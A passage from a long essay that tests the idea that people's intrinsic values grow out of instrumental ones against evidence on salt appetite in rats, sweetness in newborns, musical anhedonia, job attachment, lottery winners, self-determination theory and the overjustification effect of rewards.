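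The learning rule in the previous section can't produce this. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1 and the learning rate is 0.5. When the lever appears without salt, its value becomes −1 + 0.5 × [0 − (−1)] = −0.5. The rat should still avoid it, only less. Robinson and Berridge instead use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds the state of the body at that moment. If nothing else follows the lever, it reduces to:

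pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

In the state in which the rat was trained, κ (kappa) is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the pull is −1. If sodium shortage raised κ to 20, the logarithm would be about 3 and the pull would be −1 + 3 = 2. These numbers are only an illustration. The rat must remember that the lever means saltiness, but it doesn't need to have enjoyed saltiness before.

Deliberate action seems to work differently. In earlier studies, rats short of sodium had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that used to produce it, much as the thirsty rats had to learn what sugar water was worth. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue such as the lever explains the difference.

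It is unclear whether this counts as love at first try. The attraction was strong and immediate, and salt had never served any of the rats' goals. But the lever attracted the rats because of salt, which their bodies seemed to need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt as rewarding only while it brings the body closer to the right sodium level. Once the rats recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction, and they partly went back to avoiding it.

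A supporter of the single-kind model can fairly call the want for salt an early value, but only in the sense that rats are born with the capacity for it. No observer could have discovered it by watching what these rats wanted before the injection. If dormant capacities count as early values, a supporter can say that anyone who suddenly loves climbing had a dormant capacity to love it. We can't infer from the want for salt that people have many such capacities, because salt may be the only food that switches between punishment and reward with the state of the body, according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*.

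### Newborns and sweetness

Human babies show a liking for sweetness similar to the rats', and they have had very little time to acquire it. For *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), researchers filmed 23 newborns after giving them water, sugar solution, or an unpleasant substance (urea or quinine). People who didn't know which baby had tasted what then scored the faces. Some expressions consistently went with a particular taste and appeared more often with stronger solutions. *Developmental changes in the acceptance of the five basic tastes* adds that newborns readily accept sweet tastes and reject bitter ones. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that sugar also relieves their pain during injections.

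A baby's history begins before birth. Tastes reach the fetus through the amniotic fluid, according to *Sweetness Ratings of U.S. Infant Formulas*. In *Intrauterine Growth Restriction and the Fetal Programming of the Hedonic Response*, Ayres, Agranonik and colleagues (2012) studied sixteen one-day-old premature babies and found that those who had grown better in the womb responded more positively to sugar. The correlation was very high, at 0.86, but sixteen babies are too few to estimate it precisely.

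Something before birth may therefore affect how much a baby likes sugar. But a fetus that tastes its surroundings isn't using the taste to get anything, so this doesn't mean sweetness first served another goal. The liking for sweetness looks like a very clear example of an early value, because it appears in almost everyone before any relevant practice. Ngo's account allows for such values, so sweetness doesn't contradict it. The evidence is more useful as a standard of comparison for activities like climbing and chess, for which nobody has shown anything similar.

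### People who get nothing from music

Music is a harder case than sweetness because it doesn't feed or warm people, yet people everywhere love it. Belfi and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 5% of healthy adults have never got pleasure from music. In *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2014) studied healthy people of this kind who weren't depressed and heard music normally. These people rated pleasant music lower than others did and showed no bodily response to it, but they responded normally to winning money.

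Brain-imaging results are similar. *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* compared three groups of fifteen people who differed in how much they enjoyed music. In those who didn't enjoy it, music produced less activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, but a gambling task produced a normal amount. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes an extreme case, BW. On a questionnaire about physical pleasures, 91% of BW's answers about sounds indicated a lack of pleasure, compared with 22% of BW's other answers. For other people, the figures were about 20% and 17%.

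Josep Marco-Pallarés, a researcher in this field, told Neuroscience News that musical anhedonia is caused by a poor connection between the brain's hearing network and its reward circuit. If he is right, enjoying music requires more than good hearing and a general ability to enjoy things. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, a 2025 study, found that people with the condition still felt the usual pleasurable urge to move to a rhythm, which suggests that musical pleasure itself has separable parts.

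Twin studies can show how much of the variation in enjoyment of music among ordinary listeners is genetic. For *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025), Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues gave a questionnaire about the rewards of music to 9,169 Swedish twins, including 2,305 complete pairs. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins. In the best-fitting model, genetic differences accounted for 54% of the variation, the home the twins grew up in accounted for none, and experiences they didn't share and measurement error accounted for the rest.

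The researchers then removed the genetic effects that musical enjoyment shared with musical perception and general sensitivity to reward. Genetic differences still explained 38% of the variation in enjoyment, down from 54%, so about 70% of the genetic influence on enjoying music was separate from those two traits.

The twins' scores count against the idea that children come to love music mainly because it pleases their parents or is part of family life. If that were so, those who grew up together should resemble each other more than their genes explain. But the twins were between 37 and 64 years old and had been listening for decades, so their scores can't show whether anyone loved music at first hearing. Genes might lead a child to join a choir, and years in the choir might then produce the love.

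The questionnaire also covers things people use music for. People score higher if they enjoy bonding with others through music or if music affects their mood. Someone who puts on a cheerful song to get through the washing-up may therefore score highly without valuing the song for itself.

### From a good afternoon to an interest

Much of the evidence so far concerns liking an experience, which differs from valuing an activity. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into liking (the pleasure of getting something), wanting (the pull toward it beforehand) and learning. These usually occur together but can occur separately. The rats that had never enjoyed the taste of salt still rushed to the salt lever. A newborn's smile shows that the baby likes sugar, but not that the baby will act to get more.

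Valuing an activity involves more than liking it and wanting to do it. A woman who values climbing wants to do it properly, minds if the climbing wall closes, and may go even when she doesn't feel like it. After her first day of climbing, she has had little chance to show any of this. She might have loved the fear and the relief afterwards, which a roller coaster might give her just as well.

The educational psychologists Suzanne Hidi and Ann Renninger proposed in 2006 that interests develop in four phases. Something in a situation catches a person's attention, and the situation then holds it for a while. If she starts returning to the subject by choice, an individual interest emerges, which may become well developed as she learns more about the subject and values it more. An interest can fade at any phase, especially if nobody supports it. Their model gives no figure for how many first encounters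 lead to a lasting interest. Personal memories are a poor guide to that number, because a climber who remembers her first climb has probably forgotten a fencing class she tried once.

If this model is right, people fully value few activities at the first try. That helps the single-kind model a little, because it leaves time for crystallisation. But the attention that starts the process need not come from an earlier goal, and we still need an explanation for why the woman came back.

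A supporter could say that she came back for the pleasure. Climbing would then have served an earlier goal, starting as a means to enjoyment and later becoming an end. This is essentially Mill's account. On this account, the history prediction could almost never fail, because every enjoyable activity would count as a means to enjoyment. Pleasure would also be the goal of all these activities, and the model would have no further goal for pleasure to serve.

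### Four replies to the objection

The most natural reply is that the activity serves an early value such as curiosity or mastery. Woodworth, whose idea that means can become drives inspired Allport, also thought that people are born with a tendency to be active and to explore. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) note that he wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause". *Competence motivation* describes a similar idea that Robert White developed in 1959 and called effectance motivation. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) lists autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic psychological needs that everyone has.

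This explanation fits Harlow's monkeys very well, but it also predicts that people will accept substitutes. If climbing appeals to a woman only because it is new and difficult, she should accept juggling instead, and climbing should bore her once it is no longer new or difficult. Universal needs don't easily explain why she loves climbing while her equally curious sister can't see the point of it. Musical anhedonia is even harder to explain, because a person with it can respond normally to other rewards but get no pleasure from music. The supporter then has to add more specific early values, such as one for certain patterns of sound, to a list that already includes sweetness, salt, running and new sights. Each addition makes it harder to claim that there are only a few early values.

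Another reply is that liking for one activity spreads to similar ones. Suppose the woman's love of climbing trees has a strength of 4, and climbing rocks is 70% similar. Her liking for rock climbing should then start at about 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. This explains the skier who takes to snowboarding well. It also predicts that people will rarely love a new activity more than the old ones it resembles, so someone who was lukewarm about climbing trees but is passionate about climbing rocks would count against it.

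Anything resembles anything else in some way. If rock climbing can also gain value from its resemblance to dancing, chess and a fondness for hills, a supporter of the model can add similarities until the total matches how much someone likes climbing. A fair test would need independent judges to rate the similarities before anyone tried the activity. Similarity also can't explain the first liking in a chain. Saccharin resembles sugar, but newborn rats prefer it to a solution of the sugar in their mother's milk.

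A supporter can also say that the activity has an instrumental history that nobody has noticed, and this does happen. Garvin Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin drink and immediately put food into their stomachs through a tube. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, explains that the rats learned to prefer the flavour, though the drink contained no calories. Someone who didn't know about the tube might have thought the rats simply liked the flavour. Swithers and Davidson suggest that animals use sweetness itself to predict calories, and that experience of saccharin can weaken the connection.

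If a hidden history explains a liking, the liking should not appear without that history, and it should fade when the connection is broken. Colavita's rats went on preferring saccharin for 165 days, which is hard to explain this way. The evidence about babies is mixed. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* describes a review of thirteen studies of babies exposed to sweetness through their mothers' diet before birth or in their first six months. Six found that exposure increased how much sweet food the children later ate, and seven found no difference. Nobody can rule out a hidden history for an adult who loves climbing, so proposing one explains very little unless someone finds it.

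The remaining possibility is that crystallisation can be immediate. For *The ontogeny of face recognition* (2001), a researcher sat facing 140 babies aged nine or twelve weeks for three and a half minutes each. Calm babies came to prefer her face to a stranger's only if she both looked into their eyes and gave them sugar solution. So a new preference can form in minutes with the help of something the baby already likes. However, the researchers tested the preference straight afterwards, and preferring a face is very different from having a lasting interest.

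A growth rate high enough to explain love at the first try gives the wrong result for jobs. For climbing to gain a strength of 3 in one day while borrowing 5 from curiosity, the growth rate in the toy model would have to rise from 0.1 to 219 a year. At that rate, a job that borrows 8 from its pay would gain 4.8 of its own on the first day, so everyone would love their work after one day. Making the rate high only for enjoyable activities has the same problem as it did with pleasant jobs, because the enjoyment would then explain the love.

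### Early values or terminal values?

The appeal to early values seems the most promising of these replies, but it faces the most serious objection, which is that the single-kind model still contains terminal values under another name. If curiosity explains why the woman loves climbing, the objection applies to curiosity itself. Curiosity probably helped her ancestors survive, but she explores because she wants to find out, not because she believes exploring will help her survive. On this objection, that makes her curiosity a terminal value.

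A defender can answer that being early and influential doesn't make a value different in kind. A company's first employees may hire everyone else and still be employees. Early values can also weaken. Rats that used to work for sucrose refuse it after it has made them ill, and a child who loves sweets may grow up to prefer olives. Later goals can become as independent as early ones, as the banker's longing for the sea seems to have done. On this view, any goal can be more or less independent, and early values only differ in having some independence from the start.

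This is a good answer to the view that people are born with a fixed set of terminal values, but the classical distinction also allows acquired ones, such as a taste for black coffee. The defender has shown that curiosity and a mature love of climbing may be the same kind of want, but not that either is the same kind as wanting a lift to the climbing wall, a want that would vanish if the wall closed.

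The defender might reply that the wish for a lift is slightly independent, as Ngo's comparison with new employees implies. That keeps all goals on one scale, but it also means that early values start with a great deal of independence that no earlier goal gave them. This doesn't contradict the model, but it makes wanting things for their own sake the model's starting point, and the model doesn't explain why people begin with these wants and not others.

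### A study that could separate the replies

Researchers could recruit 600 adults and choose ten activities that hardly any of them had tried, such as bell-ringing, fly-casting and playing the theremin. Before the first session, they would measure participants' curiosity and desire for mastery, and ask what pastimes they had. Judges who didn't know the participants would rate how closely each pastime resembled each activity.

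The researchers would then assign each person three of the activities at random, on different days. For one of the three, also chosen at random, attending would earn a donation to a cause the person already cared about, so that the activity served an existing goal. Having each person try several activities would help show whether someone loved bell-ringing in particular or was enthusiastic about everything.

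After each session, participants would rate how much they had enjoyed it. A week later, with no donation on offer, they would choose between another session and various sums of money. They could also swap the session for a different activity that was equally new and difficult. A year later, the researchers would check who was still doing the activity at their own expense, which is better evidence that someone values it than a rating on the day.

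| Reply | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity serves curiosity or mastery | The most curious or ambitious people like it best and accept the swap | People pay to keep their activity and refuse the swap |
| Liking spreads from similar things | People who love similar pastimes like it best | People with no similar pastime love it just as often |
| Crystallisation is immediate | People value the activity more if it earned a donation | The donation makes no difference |
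| The history is hidden | No definite result, unless someone names the history beforehand | Animals that never had that history like the activity anyway |

Testing the last reply requires the animal experiment because researchers can't change an adult's past. For example, they could raise a young mouse so that it never associates running with food, then film its first encounter with a running wheel.

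Including twins would make the study more informative. If identical twins who had never discussed bell-ringing often fell in love with it separately, and fraternal twins seldom did, the taste probably existed in some form before either twin tried it. If the same happened with fly-casting and the theremin, and curiosity and similar pastimes couldn't explain it, a supporter of the history prediction would have to accept many early values. But if first-day enthusiasm did little to predict who was still ringing bells a year later, love at first try would be a much smaller problem for the single-kind model than it seems.

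## Jobs that people do not grow to love

Paid work poses the opposite problem to love at the first try. According to the practice prediction, people who spend forty years at a job mainly to earn money should come to value it for its own sake. Some do, but many never do, as the commenter who objected to Ngo pointed out.

After forty years, the job in the toy model would have a strength of 32 of its own, plus 8 from its pay. Someone who stopped needing the money would still want the job four-fifths as much as before. Few people nearing retirement would say this describes them.

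### Jobs, careers and callings

Wrzesniewski, McCauley and colleagues (1997), in *Jobs, Careers, And Callings*, asked 196 employees at two workplaces to rate how well three short descriptions of how people see their work fitted them. Nikolova (2025) reprints the descriptions in *Work Orientations and Economics*. People with a "job" work to support their lives outside it, and would do something else if financially secure. People with a "career" basically enjoy their work but expect to move up to a better position. People with a "calling" love their work, think it makes the world better, and would be upset if they had to stop.

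Most employees clearly placed themselves in one of three groups, seeing their work as a job, a career or a calling. Of the 135 respondents covered by World Database of Happiness' *Study Wrzesniewski et al. (1997)*, 44 rated the job description highest, 43 the career and 48 the calling. The split was just as even among 24 administrative assistants at a college, so people can do much the same work and see it very differently.

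Nikolova reports newer results from more than 2,000 Dutch workers who answered a ten-item questionnaire in 2023. One item applies the test of removing the end by asking whether they would continue their current work without pay if they were financially independent. Scores for seeing work as a job and as a calling formed separate dimensions, with a correlation of only 0.39. Other researchers treat the two as opposite ends of one scale, but Nikolova points out that one such study surveyed unemployed people and left out two of the relevant questions. If she is right, a worker can score high on both, much as a goal in the toy model can have both borrowed strength and strength of its own. She also says that the three descriptions gave noisy and inconsistent results in the Dutch sample, so the even three-way split found in 1997 may not be typical.

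A calling often includes a wish to do some good, so it isn't quite the same as a terminal value. A devoted nurse who would leave nursing if it stopped helping patients values it at least partly as a means. People may also exaggerate their enthusiasm. UIC Business' *What Employees Mean When They Say "I Love My Job"* describes research with 215 full-time employees on why people deliberately show colleagues that they enjoy their work.

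### Growing to like a job or keeping a likeable one

If long-serving employees like their work more than new ones, they may have grown to like it, or the people who disliked it may have left. Suppose 100 people start a job that 30 of them like and 70 don't, and nobody changes their mind. Each year, a tenth of those who like it leave, and so do half of those who don't. After three years, about 22 people who like the job remain, along with about 9 who don't. Departures alone have raised the share who like it from 30% to 71%.

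To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005) did this with managers who changed jobs. Chadi and Hetschko (2014) describe them as several hundred high-level managers in the United States. They were dissatisfied before they moved and much happier right afterwards, but their satisfaction then declined, a pattern Boswell and her colleagues called the honeymoon-hangover effect.

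Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of New Labor Market Entrants' Job Satisfaction Trajectories*, connect the pattern with set point theory, which holds that people's feelings return to a usual level after a change. The honeymoon may come partly from the flattering picture employers give when recruiting, and partly from relief at leaving the old job. German findings published by LSE fit the relief explanation, since satisfaction rose most among people who had chosen to quit and least among those whose company had closed.

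The British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people from 1991 to 2008, fits the practice prediction even less well. People who moved to a new employer in the same occupation gradually got used to the change. Those who also changed occupation had a larger initial rise in satisfaction, but then their satisfaction with the work itself fell steadily for at least six years. They were learning a new trade and practising it every day, so if practice makes people value a means, their satisfaction with the work should have risen.

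A sense of calling can also fade. Nikolova describes a seven-year study of amateur musicians in which it did, even among those who had felt it strongly at first. In another study, most Chinese students began with a strong calling and lost some of it as they moved from university into work. American surveys from 1973 to 2004 support Ngo slightly more, because older respondents ranked meaningful work higher, and income and promotion lower, than younger ones did. But older respondents may care less about promotion because they have already been promoted.

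Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of how much someone values their work. A teacher might become angrier with her school every year because she cares more and more about teaching. A better test would be whether she still turned up if she no longer needed the salary.

### What lottery winners do

A large lottery prize does roughly this. It resembles the outcome devaluation experiments with rats, except that the winner still wants money and has got it from somewhere else.

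The most careful evidence comes from a Swedish study, *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017), which matched about 200,000 players from three lotteries to official records of their earnings. People who buy more tickets win more, and they may differ from other people in how much they like work. The study therefore compared only players who had the same chance of each prize, such as people who had each won once in the same draw, so that luck alone decided how much each of them won.

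Winners worked slightly less. For every million kronor won (about $140,000), yearly earnings fell by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. The fall came almost at once and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 fewer hours a week on average, and the share in work fell by about two percentage points. They were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry.

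This supports the single-kind model less than it first seems to. Most people kept doing what they had been doing for pay, but a million kronor was only about six years of disposable income for a typical Swede. Someone who won that at forty would still have to earn a living, and might sensibly use the prize to work slightly less for a long time. The lack of job changes is more interesting, because if people put up with a dull job only for the pay, some winners should have moved to work they liked better. Perhaps they were attached to their jobs, or perhaps the prize was too small to make moving worth the trouble.

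Comparing winners by age roughly tests the practice prediction, because older people have usually worked for longer. For each million kronor won, earnings fell by 8.9% of the group's average among winners aged 55 to 64, compared with 4.4% among those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% among those aged 21 to 34. The oldest winners cut back the most relative to their earnings, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, because they have fewer years over which to spread the money and because the falls in kronor were similar at all ages.

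Picchio, Suetens and van Ours found that Dutch lottery winners also reduced their hours but seldom stopped working. The effect appeared mainly among young single people without children. A supporter of the practice prediction could say that these people had not yet worked long enough to become attached to their jobs, but they also had the fewest people to support, which could also explain the effect.

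Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare American lottery winners' earnings before and after their win. Households earned about $2.30 less a year for every extra $100 of wealth. The figure was $1.30 for the poorest quarter and $3.10 for the richest, though richer households also have more earnings to give up. They also found that the effects in Europe were noticeably smaller, even on comparable measures. Unless Europeans love their jobs much more than Americans do, how much people go on working must depend on more than how much they love their work.

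For prizes big enough to retire on, the evidence is less reliable. For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004) sent questionnaires to winners in Ohio and Iowa, and 16% of recipients replied. The final sample was 117 people, who had won $3.63 million on average. All but 17 were still working, and 63% were working full time for the same organisation. In one earlier study by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan, nearly 80% of people who won a million dollars quit, but in another only 11% of all winners did.

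Arvey and his colleagues also asked how central work was to each person's life. Among people with large prizes, those who considered work central were less likely to have quit. Among people with small prizes, the centrality of work made no difference, presumably because they couldn't afford to stop. This fits the idea that some people value work for more than the money. However, the researchers asked after the win, sometimes many years after, and people who had stopped working may have since decided that work was less important.

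Opinion polls are less informative because they ask people to imagine winning, but one of them separates wanting to work from wanting to keep one's current job. In CareerBuilder's *Half of U.S. Workers Would Keep Working if They Won the Lottery* (2014), a survey of 3,372 American workers, 51% said they would still work if they didn't need the money, but only 30% said they would keep their current job. About a fifth therefore wanted to work but not at the job they practised every day, and the practice prediction is about that job. Gallup found that two-thirds of its respondents would continue working after winning $10 million. McIntyre (2013), in *Many Would Keep Jobs After Winning Lottery*, reports another Gallup result, that nearly two-thirds of "engaged" workers would stay in their current job.

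Winners can also have reasons to stay other than loving the work. They may doubt that the money will last. Some would miss their colleagues or the respect that comes with the position, and others would be bored at home. Nikolova mentions a proposal to add two orientations to the usual three, one for people who work to belong to a group and one for those who work to keep busy. People with a strong work ethic may believe that an able-bodied adult ought to have a job. One of Arvey's respondents, a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million, said that winning would not affect his work habits. He may love driving a bus, but duty or routine seems at least as likely a reason.

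In all these cases the job served several ends, and the prize made it unnecessary for only one of them. A winner who stays for her coworkers' company is still using the job as a means. To show that the job itself had become an end, researchers would have to give her company, respect and something to do all day outside the job, and find that she still wanted to go to work.

### Reasons that people make their own

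Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s, offers a different account of how people come to care about tasks they once did only because they had to. Deci and Ryan call this process internalisation. They separate intrinsic motivation, where a person does something because it is interesting or enjoyable, from extrinsic motivation, where she does it for a separate result. They divide extrinsic motivation into four types, according to how far she has made the reason her own.

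Suppose a care worker has to write notes on each resident at the end of her shift. At first she does it because her manager checks, which is external regulation. Later she might do it because she would feel guilty if she didn't, which Deci and Ryan call introjected regulation. The pressure now comes from inside her, but she still experiences it as pressure. If she comes to agree that the notes matter because the night staff rely on them, this is identified regulation. If that reason also fits with her other values and her idea of herself as someone who looks after people properly, it is integrated regulation.

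| Type of motivation | Why she writes the notes | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| External | Her manager checks them | The manager stops checking |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty otherwise | She stops judging herself by her notes |
| Identified | The night staff need them | The night staff no longer need them |
| Integrated | They are part of caring for people, which is central to who she is | They no longer help her care for anyone |
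| Intrinsic | She enjoys writing them | She stops enjoying it |

On this theory, time alone does very little to make people internalise a reason. They internalise it when the situation meets their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. The manager could help by explaining what the notes are for, letting the care worker decide how to write them, and treating her as a colleague. A manager who only threatens her may keep her at the first stage for thirty years. The theory explains the dull job much better than the toy model does.

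The theory also conflicts with crystallisation. Deci and Ryan hold that even integrated regulation is extrinsic, so on their account the care worker still writes the notes for the sake of something else. Suppose the home buys a system that records everything more accurately than she can. If her motivation is integrated, she should be glad to stop writing and spend the time with residents. If writing the notes has crystallised into a goal in itself, she should miss it, or at least be reluctant to give it up.

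The notes keep coming after the manager stops checking because they now serve a different purpose, but an observer could easily conclude that a means has outlasted its purpose. Some cases that seem to support the persistence prediction may be like this. Allport's craftsman, who keeps doing careful work when his income no longer depends on it, may do so because he cares about the people who will use what he makes.

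The evidence for the theory is extensive, but most of it doesn't address whether a fully accepted reason stays extrinsic. Large meta-analyses in education and health care link the more self-directed kinds of motivation to better results. This suggests that the types are worth telling apart, although researchers still dispute how to measure them. A task that had crystallised should also lead to more effort and persistence, so these findings don't distinguish the two cases. The claim that the reason stays extrinsic is largely a matter of definition. Testing it would require making the substitution in the care home and recording who was pleased.

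Everyday experience seems to support Deci and Ryan here. Nikolova gives the example of a teacher who sees educating students as a calling but finds the administrative paperwork meaningless. The paperwork serves something she values very highly, so in the toy model it should borrow a great deal of strength and soon have plenty of its own. But hardly any teachers seem to become fond of paperwork, even after doing it for decades.

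### Expecting to find a passion or to develop one

People disagree about whether they can grow to love a job. *Finding a Fit or Developing It* (Chen, Ellsworth and Schwarz, 2015) calls people who think passion comes from finding the right line of work "fit theorists", and people who think it grows over time "develop theorists". Its four studies examined what each group expected from work, what they prioritized and how they fared.

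Fit theorists want to enjoy a job from the start because they take enjoyment as a sign that it suits them. If they don't enjoy it, they tend to conclude that they chose badly. In USC Dornsife's *Fulfillment at Work*, Patricia Chen says that develop theorists are more willing to put other goals first and probably to tolerate not enjoying a job at first. According to the World Economic Forum's summary (2015), fit theorists were more likely to say that their job had suited them at the beginning, but the two groups were now about equally passionate, satisfied and successful, and earned similar amounts.

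This is the best evidence so far that people can grow to love their work, since develop theorists apparently started further behind and caught up, but it has two problems. It relies on people's memories of how well the job suited them at first, and a fit theorist who loves her work now may well remember it as having been right all along. The develop theorists whose passion never developed may also have left, as in the example of the 100 employees.

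Even if the catching up was real, practice may not have caused it. In later experiments, students who learned to think of passion as something that develops became more likely to say they would cultivate an interest in their subject, and some of the effects lasted up to a year. Someone who looks for the interesting part of her work is doing more than repeating it for money. Norbert Schwarz, one of the researchers, said it was not yet clear how anyone could develop a passion for a job they despise.

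### Can the practice prediction be repaired?

One repair is to assume that unpleasantness blocks crystallisation. In the toy model, we could multiply the growth rate by a pleasantness score between 0 and 1. Over ten years, a job that borrows 8 from its pay would then gain nothing with a score of 0, and 4 with a score of 0.5. A critic can still object that people simply like pleasant jobs.

The repaired model can be tested against the critic's view because pay still matters in it. If two people do equally pleasant work for ten years and one needs the money twice as much, her job borrows twice as much strength, so she should end up caring twice as much about the work itself. On the critic's view, her need for money should make no difference to how much she likes the work. The repaired model's prediction is new, and it is risky because there is evidence that paying people for something can make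 them like it less.

Another repair uses plex's idea of managed goals. Perhaps a job would crystallise if the person's other goals did not manage it, but people who work for money keep checking whether the job is still worth it. They compare salaries, count the days to their holiday and think about leaving. By itself this explains too much, since one can say of any job that failed to crystallise that other goals were managing it. Researchers could test the idea by randomly choosing half of a company's new employees and asking them every month to work out what the job earns them and whether another would pay better. If the idea is right, those employees should be less attached to the work than the rest after some years. If they are equally attached, the checking was probably not what prevented crystallisation.

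The repair that best fits the evidence is to assume that only some features of a job crystallise. A retired postman may not miss the early mornings or the dogs but may still want to walk the streets and talk to people. This would explain why so many of CareerBuilder's respondents wanted to work but not in their current job, and why some of the lottery winners in Arvey's study went part time or started a business. It would also explain why satisfaction falls after a change of occupation, if most of what people do all day remains only a means to something else.

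But the postman, like Allport's student, may have found only what he would have liked anyway. In the toy model, the features of a job that do most to bring in the pay should crystallise most strongly. A salesman on commission should therefore grow attached mainly to closing sales, and much less to lunch with his colleagues, which earns him nothing. If people instead miss the parts of a job that they enjoyed in their first month, whether or not those parts helped them earn money, they kept what they already liked and practice added little.

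Researchers could find out by asking new employees to rate each part of their work in the first week, before anyone has had time to leave, and again every year. They could also use Swedish records to find lottery winners who had earlier lost a job of twenty years because the company closed, and compare each with a winner of the same age and prize who never had to change jobs. If the practice prediction is right, the winners who have been in their current jobs longer should cut their hours less.

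## Paying people for what they like, and for effort

In the toy model, each purpose an activity serves adds to how much people come to value it for itself. Someone who is paid for a hobby should therefore be at least as fond of it after the payments stop as she was before they began. Psychologists have tested this since about 1970, and their best-known result is that people end up less fond of the activity.

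### A gold star for drawing

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with 51 nursery-school children, chosen because they liked drawing with felt-tip pens during free play. An experimenter took each child to a separate room to draw for about six minutes. Some children first agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a red ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise when they finished, and the rest got nothing.

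One to two weeks later the pens were back in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror timed the children. Those who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received it as a surprise.

The most important comparison is with the surprise group. These children had also won a certificate and had no more chance than the first group of winning another, so disappointment can't easily explain why the first group drew so little. Unlike the surprise group, the first group had drawn in order to get a certificate. Lepper and his colleagues suggested that a child in the first group looks back and concludes that she draws for certificates. They called this overjustification because she had more reason to draw than she needed.

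The finding covers only some rewards. Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) wrote that the early experiments showed harm from rewards that were unnecessary, conspicuous and conditional on doing the activity. Wages for cleaning an office are conspicuous and conditional, but few people would call them unnecessary.

### What the other experiments found

In a 1999 meta-analysis, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments that had rewarded people for a task and then checked how willing they were to do it without a reward. According to Chicago Booth, the three also gathered unpublished research, which matters because journals tend to reject experiments that find no effect.

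Most of the experiments measured "free choice", which is how long a person carries on with the task when left alone with it and some other things to do. Many experimenters also asked people how interesting they found the task. The table gives the average differences between people who were rewarded and people who weren't, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary).

| Reward | Unpaid time on the task | Reported interest |
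|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected prize or money | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Expected, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Expected, for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Expected, for doing well | −0.28 | No clear effect |

A difference of −0.40 is a moderate effect. If the times follow a bell curve, about 66% of unrewarded people would spend longer on the task than the average rewarded person. The effects on reported interest are less than half as large, so rewards seem to change what people do afterwards more than what they say they like. Prizes and money tended to reduce children's motivation more than college students'.

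Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found no general harm from rewards in a 1994 meta-analysis. Deci and his colleagues objected that it averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had no interest to lose. In 2001, Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce separated the two. They found that rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, even these defenders of rewards found that a prize or payment did harm if people expected it and it depended only loosely on how well they did, but not if it was closely tied to performance.

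By then the two sides agreed about cases like the drawing experiment, but they still disagreed about rewards for doing well and about how much schools and employers needed to worry.

In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined results from more than 200,000 people and found that those with more intrinsic motivation performed better, whether or not there were incentives. But how well people perform while a bonus is available is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

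Some of the people in these experiments may also have just been resting. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, describe a study by Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky in which engagement fell but quickly recovered. The participants apparently felt they had worked enough and deserved a break. In his dissertation, Goswami (2016) found that the drop after a reward was smaller when the task was easier or the incentive larger. The usual explanations don't predict this. If being paid leads people to conclude that they work for money, a larger payment should strengthen that conclusion and make the drop larger.

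Needing a rest could explain what people do in the ten minutes after a paid session, but not why children who had drawn for six minutes were still drawing less a week or two later.

### The runner finds a sponsor

The runner who both enjoyed running and wanted to be healthy shows why these results are awkward for the practice prediction. A run was worth 0.2 to her for itself and 0.3 for her health, or 0.5 in total. Suppose a sponsor starts paying her, which adds 0.4, but running for money halves her enjoyment to 0.1. While she is paid, a run is worth 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she runs more than before, and anyone who watched her only during this period would think the money had made her keener on running. When the sponsor stops paying, her enjoyment is still 0.1, so a run is worth 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, less than the original 0.5.

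The toy model doesn't allow for this. The drawing experiment doesn't refute the practice prediction, which is about means that people pursue for a long time. These children already liked drawing for its own sake, and six minutes isn't long. But a supporter can't assume that more purposes lead to more attachment, because a child can have one more reason to draw and end up drawing less.

The classical account doesn't explain the result either. Yudkowsky's ideal agent has fixed utilities, so it would draw more while it could win a certificate and then return to its earlier level. Someone who distinguishes terminal from instrumental values has to add that a terminal value can weaken when the valued activity becomes a means to something else, and needs a psychological theory to predict when that happens.

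### When a means and its end fuse

The most developed theory of this sort replaces the two categories with a continuum of "intrinsicality". *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) defines intrinsic motivation as the perceived fusion of a means with its end. The more a person experiences an activity and its goal as one thing, the more intrinsically motivated the activity is.

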